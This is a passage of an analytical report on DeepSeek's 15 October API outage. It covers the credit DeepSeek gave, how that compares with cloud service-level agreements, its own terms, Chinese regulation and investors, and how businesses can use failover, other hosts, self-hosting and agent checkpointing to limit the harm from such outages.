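A customer who spends 700 yuan a week, spread evenly over day and night, would have lost about 20 yuan of use and got back 700, because the outage lasted 4.9 of the week's 168 hours. Most businesses work during the day, and the outage fell on a weekday morning, so they probably lost more than this. The table counts every API request during the outage as failed, which probably overstates the loss.

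| When the customer spends 700 yuan a week | Use lost on 15 October | Credit as a multiple of lost use |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, day and night | 20 yuan | 34 |
| Weekdays, 9:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 | 60 yuan | 12 |
| Weekdays, 9:00–12:00 | 140 yuan | 5 |
| Thursdays, 9:00–12:00 | 700 yuan | 1 |

The last case is the worst possible for a customer with a regular weekly pattern of use. The refunded period included one Thursday, so even someone who used the API only on Thursday mornings got back as much as they had missed. The period also began the day after China's National Day holiday, and a refund of spending from the week before it would have been worth much less to most Chinese businesses.

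Customers paid nothing for requests that never reached the model, because those requests used no tokens. Apart from answers that broke off halfway, they had paid for almost nothing they did not receive, so nearly all of the credit was a gift.

The gift cost DeepSeek less than its face value because the company gave computing time instead of cash. Only customers who kept using the API could benefit.

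### What cloud companies promise

Many cloud companies set out such compensation in advance in a service-level agreement (SLA), which promises a level of availability and a credit if the company misses it. In *焦点｜DeepSeek突发宕机* (2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, Sikai noted that big cloud companies usually promise 99.9 or 99.95 per cent availability. Model companies have no common standard, and many smaller ones promise nothing. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* also describes large businesses that buy AI services on standard terms with no uptime guarantee. Redress is a consultancy paid to negotiate better terms, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but DeepSeek's contract fits its description.

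Alibaba Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer the closest comparisons, since both sell access to AI models through an API. Alibaba Cloud's *大模型服务平台百炼模型推理服务等级协议* (2026) and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) both promise 99.9 per cent availability each month, which allows about 45 minutes of downtime in October. A complete outage of 4.9 hours would have cut the month's availability to 99.34 per cent. Under either contract, the customer could claim 10 per cent of the monthly bill.

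| For a customer spending 100 yuan a day | Promised availability | Credit for such an outage | How the customer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 700 yuan | Automatically |
| Alibaba Cloud | 99.9% | 310 yuan | By claiming within two months |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | 310 yuan | By claiming within two billing cycles, with logs of the errors |

DeepSeek's credit was worth about 23 per cent of a month's bill, close to the 25 per cent that Alibaba Cloud and Amazon would pay if availability fell below 99 per cent. In October, that would have required more than seven hours of complete failure.

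The API failed only partially on 15 October, but a partial failure can be enough for the 10 per cent credit. Both companies calculate the share of a customer's requests that fail in each five-minute interval, then average over the month. The outage covered almost 59 of October's 8,928 intervals. A customer would therefore have qualified if more than about 15 per cent of its requests during the outage had failed, even with no other faults that month.

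Some claims could still fail under other providers' detailed rules, whereas DeepSeek applied no such tests. Amazon counts an interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available, and Alibaba Cloud assumes there were no errors if it received fewer than five valid requests. A customer who gave up or switched providers after the first few errors would have a weaker claim than one who kept trying. Amazon also excludes failures caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly.

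The cloud executive who spoke to The Paper called credits a routine response to cloud faults and said that model companies often reset quotas or give subsidies. A credit was therefore normal, but this one was more than twice what either of these contracts would have required.

Customers of Alibaba Cloud and Amazon have one advantage in knowing beforehand what they can claim. DeepSeek chose to pay in October and could choose not to after the next outage. None of the reports on the 110-minute outage of 3 November mentions a credit.

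### What DeepSeek's own terms promise

DeepSeek's contract did not require the refund. In its API terms, DeepSeek (2025) provides the service "as is" and "as available", and does not guarantee that it will be uninterrupted. The terms exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, and cap DeepSeek's total liability at what the customer spent on the service in the past twelve months. Customers can ask for unspent money back, but not for money they have already used, which is what the credit returned.

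The newer API terms, the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 29 April and keep the same cap. They add that the company is not liable for interruptions from power cuts, hacking attacks or other causes beyond its reasonable control. If these terms apply, the cause of the outage, which is unknown, could affect the company's liability. A failure at a cloud partner might fall under this exclusion, but an engineer's mistake presumably would not.

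A customer claiming a broken promise would have a better case under the general terms of use, which cover both the chatbot and the API. In those terms, DeepSeek (2026) promises to keep the service stable with measures "not less than industry practices". A customer could argue that DeepSeek fell short of industry practice because it had "single-point dependencies" to remove. But Amazon and OpenAI have had long outages too, and DeepSeek's API has been about as reliable as Anthropic's. The same terms also disclaim any guarantee of uninterrupted service. The argument would probably fail without evidence about the cause of the outage, and only DeepSeek has that evidence.

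### Losses that the credit did not cover

A refund based on API spending has little to do with what an outage costs a business. The customer who spends 700 yuan a week in office hours, for example, missed 60 yuan of use. If its product earns 50 yuan per yuan of API use, it lost up to 3,000 yuan of sales that morning. The credit covers the loss only if the product earns less than about 12 yuan per yuan of API use, or if most of its buyers came back in the afternoon.

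DeepSeek's low prices widen the gap between a customer's losses and its credit. If the company had charged half as much for the same tokens, the customer would have lost the same sales but received half the credit.

Interrupted work adds to the losses. Tian Feng told The Paper that when companies use AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, losses grow with the length of the task. An agent that stops halfway may leave half-edited files and have to start again from the beginning. He said that "the more AI resembles an employee," the more an outage resembles a work stoppage. A business can reduce these losses by having its agents save their progress, but few would have planned for a five-hour outage.

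The choice of week also produced some arbitrary results. A company that launched its product on 15 October, after a week of light testing, received almost nothing for a ruined launch. Another that had just finished a large one-off job might have received thousands of yuan without needing the API that morning. DeepSeek could have avoided the first problem by letting customers choose a more typical week, but this would have slowed payment and led to more disputes. People who used DeepSeek through another company's product depended on that company to pass on any credit it received.

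The notice offered chatbot users nothing and did not mention the chatbot, although it was the service that stopped completely. These users pay no fees, so DeepSeek had nothing to refund, but it could have apologised and explained the failure in the app at almost no cost. The general terms allow for liability of up to $100 even to users who have paid nothing, but they exclude most indirect losses, probably including the consequences of a late thesis.

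### The missing explanation

DeepSeek did not answer when Liu, reporting for Yicai, asked about the cause on the morning of the outage. By early December, seven weeks later, no outlet had reported a more specific explanation from the company than its notice to API customers.

Tian argued that explaining what went wrong is half of reliability. He told The Paper that open weights give DeepSeek a technical backup but can't make up for lost trust. Another company can handle DeepSeek's requests but can't tell customers why DeepSeek's servers failed.

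Knowing the cause of the outage could help customers protect themselves. Moving work out of peak hours could help a business if DeepSeek ran short of computing power, but not if a shared login system or database failed.

DeepSeek had good reasons to give a short or delayed explanation, but weaker ones for giving none after seven weeks. Its engineers may not have understood the whole failure on the first afternoon, and a detailed description of a weak point could help an attacker. Most of its competitors do not explain their outages either. But OpenAI published a detailed account of its December 2024 outage, and DeepSeek itself has described its servers and models at length in technical papers. It could have said whether the fault lay in capacity, software or a supplier without revealing much.

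The refund was therefore fair compensation for the lost service, though not for lost business. The explanation was inadequate, and more credit would not have made up for that.

### What Chinese law requires

Article 13 of China's interim measures on generative AI services, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), requires providers to offer safe, stable and continuous service so that people can use it normally. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The duty clearly covers DeepSeek's chatbot. It probably covers the API too, because the measures count companies that offer such services through an API as providers.

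The duty in Article 13 is too general to show whether DeepSeek broke the law. The article sets no minimum availability or maximum outage length, and does not mention compensation or publishing a cause. If read literally, it would put every provider in breach several times a year. A regulator would more likely ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions and whether the faults kept recurring.

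The penalties are also mild. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final measures dropped the draft's fines and the power to end a service permanently. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first seek a correction, then order a suspension if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Suspension makes sense for illegal content, but it would be an odd penalty for failing to provide continuous service because it would interrupt the service again.

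A separate set of rules requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The rules took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). They cover anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one (China Law Library, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), reportable incidents include not only attacks but also hardware and software failures that cause harm and affect the country, society or the economy.

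DLA Piper describes a four-hour reporting deadline for certain incidents. If that deadline applied to DeepSeek and the four hours began at 8:11, the company had to report by 12:11, before it had fixed the service.

Whether the outage was serious enough depends on how the rules grade incidents. The draft of December 2023 came with a grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, whose thresholds may differ from the final ones. Its highest grade included a complete failure of critical information infrastructure for more than six hours, disruption to the work or life of more than 30 per cent of a province's people, and direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. DeepSeek's outage was shorter than six hours, and no source says the government classes the company as critical infrastructure. Nobody has published an estimate of the losses. Under the draft, the outage could still have belonged to a lower grade.

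No outlet has reported an investigation, a warning or a penalty over the outage. The authorities may still have taken an interest, since companies report incidents to regulators rather than to the public. DeepSeek may have given the Cyberspace Administration an explanation that its customers have never seen.

### Investors and the planned listing

The outage did not stop DeepSeek from raising money. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), published eight days later, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had completed a private funding round at nearly double its initial target. China News Weekly put the round at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value after it at 615.5 billion. Nearly 30 institutions took part, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL. But investors usually negotiate such deals over weeks or months, so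 many had probably decided to invest before the outage.

The investors who spoke to the magazine disagreed about how much reliability matters. Huang Lichong, president of Huisheng International Capital, warned that if the problems persist, investors will eventually reconsider the premium they pay for DeepSeek. He expected the share listing to be the real test. The Hong Kong investor who urged DeepSeek to add capacity was less worried, and attributed the problems to growing pains in its infrastructure rather than a flaw in its business model or technology. The two views are compatible for now, because the second depends on money being able to solve the problem and DeepSeek has just raised plenty, but growing pains would be a less convincing explanation after another year of long outages.

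DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's section for technology companies. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) reported in September, citing Reuters, that the company had hired a bank to prepare the offering. In July, TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was expected to apply in late 2026 or early 2027. China News Weekly still reported that it could file at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

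No outlet had reported a public filing by early December, so there was no prospectus to check for the cause. A prospectus normally describes the main risks to a business, and buyers of the shares will want to know whether the October failure could happen again. The prospectus may mention outages only in general terms, but the exchange can ask for more detail while reviewing the application.

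## Whether businesses should rely on one model provider

A company that builds on DeepSeek's API has to decide whether to arrange a substitute before the next outage. The decision depends mainly on how much an outage costs the company, and coverage of the 15 October outage contains little hard evidence on that.

### Reported harm and possible harm

Outlets reported no harm to businesses beyond the failed requests and abnormal responses that Zhao described. No outlet named a company whose product stopped or quoted a business that had lost an order. China News Weekly came closest by quoting a technical expert at a well-known Chinese company, under the pseudonym Liu Yang, who said that products connected to the model stop when the website and the API fail together. The expert was speaking about such outages in general, and on 15 October the API apparently still answered some requests.

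Other accounts describe what could have happened. In the Huxiu column, published at 12:22, before the outage ended, Sikai warned small companies of lost orders and broken contracts. Tian Feng's example of agents with half-edited files is also hypothetical, and no outlet found a particular agent that had lost its work. According to The Paper, OpenCSG, a community for open models, told its readers that the effect on a company depends on how much of its work passes through the model. Nobody has published a total of the losses.

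A better-documented case involves OpenAI's models, which some customers of the speech technology company Deepgram use in voice agents. On 12 February 2026, Deepgram reported raised error rates from these models. Its *Issues with downstream LLM provider in Voice Agent API* (2026) told those customers to set up several model providers, including at least one other than OpenAI. Deepgram closed the incident almost 28 hours later, though the errors may have ended sooner.

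### The case for several providers

Sikai, like Deepgram, recommends that a company put a layer of its own software between its product and the model, connect two or three model APIs to that layer, and have it switch automatically when one fails. Sikai does not think ordinary companies should train their own models, and considers a company independent if it can move to another supplier within hours or minutes.

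The strongest part of this argument is that it covers more than outages. DeepSeek also raised its prices in August and planned to withdraw a model in September. A company that can already switch providers has some protection against both kinds of change.

A business that can choose among hosts may also get faster service in normal times. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that choosing among hosts gave about 90 per cent more tokens per second than going to DeepSeek directly. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data, so they have an interest in the result.

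### How failover works

DeepSeek announced the outage only on its status page, so a product that switches providers automatically has to detect the fault from its own requests. It could, for example, switch when five of the last 20 requests have failed. If one request in 100 normally fails, and failures are independent, the chance of five or more failures in a given 20 requests is about one in 730,000. In a partial outage that stops half of all requests, the chance is above 99 per cent. The product also needs its own time limit, because DeepSeek may keep a request waiting for ten minutes before closing the connection.

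Some failed requests appear to succeed. Li and colleagues found hosts that returned the success code "200 OK" but then sent nothing, or sent an error message in place of the answer. *FailureAtlas* describes a worse fault, in which the software between a product and the model merged two separate instructions to outside tools into one garbled instruction. A product therefore has to check that each answer has content and is in the right format.

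Once the product detects a fault, it stops sending ordinary requests to the failed service. Engineers call this a circuit breaker. Without it, every user waits for a request to time out before the product tries the substitute, and the abandoned requests add to the load on the failed service while it recovers.

The product then sends its requests to the substitute, with the whole conversation attached. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for a company that sells switching software, tested 750 switches from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. Each conversation began with a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and the user asked about it just after the switch. With the full conversation, the second model answered correctly in 744 cases. With only the last message, it never did, which was inevitable because that message did not contain the fact. The usual API format includes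 the conversation in every request, so most products should avoid this problem unless they rely on a provider to store the history.

One of their early versions kept the histories of 100 simultaneous conversations in a single shared store, and the substitute received pieces of other people's conversations. In another test, they sent 100 conversations to a service that allowed 15 requests a minute, and the many retries that followed got them locked out. A company should therefore arrange a high enough request limit with its substitute provider in advance.

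While the substitute handles requests, the product sends the failed service a test request every minute or so. Once a test succeeds, the product should return its traffic in stages, because a fix may not last. In the long outage of 30 March, the first fix that DeepSeek reported lasted less than an hour.

### How much a second service helps

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash API has recently been available 99.46 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's API 99.5 per cent. If their faults were independent, both would be down together 0.0027 per cent of the time (0.0054 × 0.005), or about 14 minutes a year, compared with 47 hours for DeepSeek alone.

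No real product would do that well. Four faults a month, roughly what the Flash API had in October, would add 96 minutes of downtime a year if the product took two minutes to notice each one and switch. Shared faults matter even more. If the substitute were also down for just one-twentieth of DeepSeek's downtime, both would be down for more than two and a half hours.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year |
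|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 47 hours |
| Two independent services, instant switching | 14 minutes |
| Two independent services, two minutes to switch, four faults a month | 1.8 hours |
| Two services that share a twentieth of DeepSeek's downtime, instant switching | 2.6 hours |

Two providers can share a cloud company without their customers knowing. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 took down ChatGPT and Perplexity on the same day. BTW Media reported that OpenAI was working with an infrastructure supplier it did not name to fix a problem affecting 12 parts of its API. If the insider who spoke to Zhongxin Jingwei was right that a cloud partner's gateway was involved in the DeepSeek outage, a second provider using the same partner might also have failed on 15 October.

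Diverted users can also overload a substitute that was working normally. Suppose DeepSeek handles 1,000 requests a second, and a smaller host handles 100 but could manage 150. If a tenth of DeepSeek's traffic moves there, the host receives 200 and has to refuse a quarter of them. Twenty such hosts could just absorb all of DeepSeek's traffic if it spread evenly, but it probably would not, because many products would choose the same cheap host. Diverted conversations also take more computation than usual, because the new host has none of their text in its cache.

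The switching layer can fail as well. OpenRouter had an outage in February 2026 that lasted 35 minutes, more than twice the 14 minutes in the calculation. OpenRouter (2026) explains that a cache lost its connections to the database and then came back empty, which left the database with more lookups than it could handle. For most of the outage, users saw an error that normally means their access key is wrong. A product that treated this error as a bad key would not have switched. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a direct connection to at least one provider.

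### Other hosts of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's customers can switch to another company that runs the same weights, an option that users of closed models lack. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 providers on AI Ping offered at least one DeepSeek model. After the October update, OpenRouter listed 29 hosts for V4.1 Flash, including Alibaba, Baidu and Google. DeepSeek was not among them because it now serves the newer version.

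No outlet reported how these hosts performed on the morning of 15 October. OpenRouter's listing shows uptime only for the previous three days, so later readings do not cover the outage. Hosts that run the weights on their own servers should have kept working unless they shared a supplier with DeepSeek or received too much diverted traffic. A reseller that only passes requests to DeepSeek would have failed with it, so customers should ask a host whether it runs the model itself.

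Switching between hosts works well in ordinary conditions, according to later figures. Over one 24-hour period, OpenRouter answered 99.85 per cent of requests for V4.1 Flash, and estimated that it would have answered 98.29 per cent without switching. By that estimate, switching prevented about nine-tenths of failures. If hosts failed independently, even one retry elsewhere should have cut failures to about 0.03 per cent, but the rate was 0.15 per cent. Some customers restrict which hosts may receive their requests, and some requests probably fail on every host, which may explain the gap. Opper, a smaller competitor, advertises 100 per cent uptime over 30 days with three hosts, and 99.88 per cent for the average host alone. Both companies sell switching, and neither set of figures covers an outage like the one on 15 October.

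### Whether the substitute behaves the same

The same prompt may produce different results on different models. Where DeepSeek reliably returns only a table, another company's model may add an introduction, which breaks the program that reads the table. A business therefore has to test its prompts and tools on every model it might switch to, and test them again whenever a supplier updates its model. This testing is probably the largest cost of using two different models.

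Switching to another host of the same model avoids most of that work. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared competing hosts of six open models on identical tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.1, every host scored 100 per cent on short tests of mathematics and classification, and between 93 and 100 per cent on extracting facts from text. These tests were easy and would not reveal small differences in accuracy. The slowest host took up to 68 times as long as the fastest.

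On harder tasks, some hosts of other models did much worse than their competitors. One host of Meta's Llama 3.3 was nearly normal on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were usually faster, but not reliably more accurate or more available. Always choosing the cheapest host would have given clearly worse answers in 28 per cent of the combinations of model and task, and always choosing the most expensive would have done so in 17 per cent. The best choice also changed in 4 of 17 combinations within 13 days, so a company needs to test its substitute more than once.

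A model's tool use may vary more between hosts than its knowledge does. OpenRouter's published scores for a handful of V4.1 Flash hosts ranged from 89.1 to 91.0 per cent on a test of science questions, and from 71.4 to 76.7 per cent on a test in which the model uses tools to help simulated customers. Some of the spread in the tool-use scores may be chance, but a real gap of five points would be noticeable in an agent that calls tools hundreds of times.

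Hosts also differ in how much text they accept and which request formats they support. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, for the average model, about 12 accepted OpenAI's format and fewer than four accepted Anthropic's. A company that builds on Anthropic's format therefore has fewer hosts to switch to.

### Where the data may go

An automatic switch can send a customer's text to a company or country that the customer never agreed to. Each product therefore needs a list of permitted hosts for each kind of data, and the switching software has to follow it even when every permitted host is down. This leaves some businesses with far fewer hosts to choose from. For example, OpenRouter does not offer V4.1 Flash through its service that keeps requests inside the European Union, though Opper names four hosts that keep data there. Chinese companies that must keep data in China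 can use domestic hosts such as Alibaba and Baidu.

Sikai goes further and advises companies to keep sensitive data away from public models and process it with open models on their own machines.

### Running the model oneself

OpenCSG, which has an interest in that approach because it promotes open models, makes the fullest case for it. It told The Paper that the outage made an abstract dependency concrete, because a company's own systems kept running while part of its work waited for another company to recover. It advises companies to sort their tasks into those that can stay with an outside service, those that a model on a local computer can handle, and those that justify building their own servers. Its strongest argument is that running the model gives a company more control. The company chooses when to update the model, knows the cause of every fault, and can decide which work to restore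 first.

Some organisations already run their own copies of open models. Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers its staff and students DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other open models from its own network centre, according to SJTU's *本地大模型API使用文档*. Its DeepSeek model is older than V4.1 Flash and accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time, compared with about a million. For companies without their own machines, Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy DeepSeek-V4 and DeepSeek-R1* describes how to start a private copy on rented servers with one click. According to a Yicai headline of 20 October, DeepSeek has also published the software it uses to run its models, which may make running a copy easier.

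Keeping a model running is harder than starting it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models, and traced the main problems to the surrounding software, settings and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. API customers pay their provider to manage those parts. Large providers also have remedies that small teams lack. Ranganathan and colleagues found that engineers at Microsoft eased many serious incidents by sending traffic elsewhere or adding capacity, which a company with one server cannot do.

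A company that ran its own model at 99 per cent availability would lose 88 hours a year, almost twice as many as with DeepSeek. If it used the same server as a backup for DeepSeek, and their faults were independent, both would be down at the same time for only 28 minutes a year, but the company would have to pay for the server even when it was idle.

### When it makes sense to accept outages

Many companies would be right to do nothing in response to the outage, although none of the commentators on it argued for that. A second provider and the software to use it take money and attention every week, while long outages happen a few times a year. The extra software also introduces faults, as OpenRouter's outage and the mixed-up conversations in Pandey and Singh's test show. Much of the work that companies give to models, such as summarising yesterday's documents, can wait a few hours.

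A company can estimate whether a backup is worth buying by dividing its yearly cost by the hours of outage it would prevent, here about 47, and comparing the result with what an hour of outage costs the company. The backup costs in the table are assumptions. The first is $10,000 a year for engineers to build and test the switch, since a second API costs almost nothing while unused. The second is the rent for one server with eight graphics processors, enough to hold V4.1 Flash, at $3 per processor per hour.

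| Backup | Assumed yearly cost | Worth it if an hour of outage costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider's API | $10,000 | $210 |
| One idle rented server | $210,000 | $4,400 |

The small business that spends 700 yuan a week on the API may have lost 3,000 yuan of sales on 15 October, or at most about $90 an hour, so it should probably accept the outages. A company that sells a coding assistant to thousands of programmers could easily lose more than $210 an hour and should have a second host. Few companies would lose $4,400 an hour, so an idle server makes sense mainly for those whose data cannot go to another host.

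These thresholds are probably too low, because the 47 hours come from a bad three months and some would fall at night. If half of those hours did no harm, the thresholds would double. But the calculation leaves out customers who cancel after an outage and the bargaining power a company gains from being able to switch providers.

Renting a server only when an outage begins would be much cheaper. Downloading the model's 511 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about seven minutes, and starting it takes several more. That would have been fast enough on 15 October, if a server had been available while others were also looking for one. It would not help with most of DeepSeek's faults, half of which ended within 16 minutes.

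### Saving an agent's progress

Whichever of these choices a company makes, its agents need to record each completed step in permanent storage. If an outage interrupts a 60-step task at a random point, an agent that keeps its progress only in memory may lose 30 steps on average, while one that records each step loses only the step that was interrupted.

The record has to include the conversation so far, the state of any files the agent has changed, and the results of the tools it has used. Actions that affect the outside world need more care. If an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before it records the step, it may pay again when it restarts. Developers usually prevent this by giving each action a unique number and storing it before the agent acts. After a restart, the agent can check whether the payment service has already processed a payment with that number.

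With such a record, an agent can also continue on another host. The new host has to read the whole history again, but at $0.30 per million tokens, a common price among the hosts on OpenRouter's listing, reading a history of 200,000 tokens costs six cents. Continuing on a different model is riskier. Pandey and Singh showed that a second model can recall a fact from a conversation it did not take part in, but finishing a program that another model left half-written is much harder. For work like that, a company may do better to pause the agent until DeepSeek's service returns.
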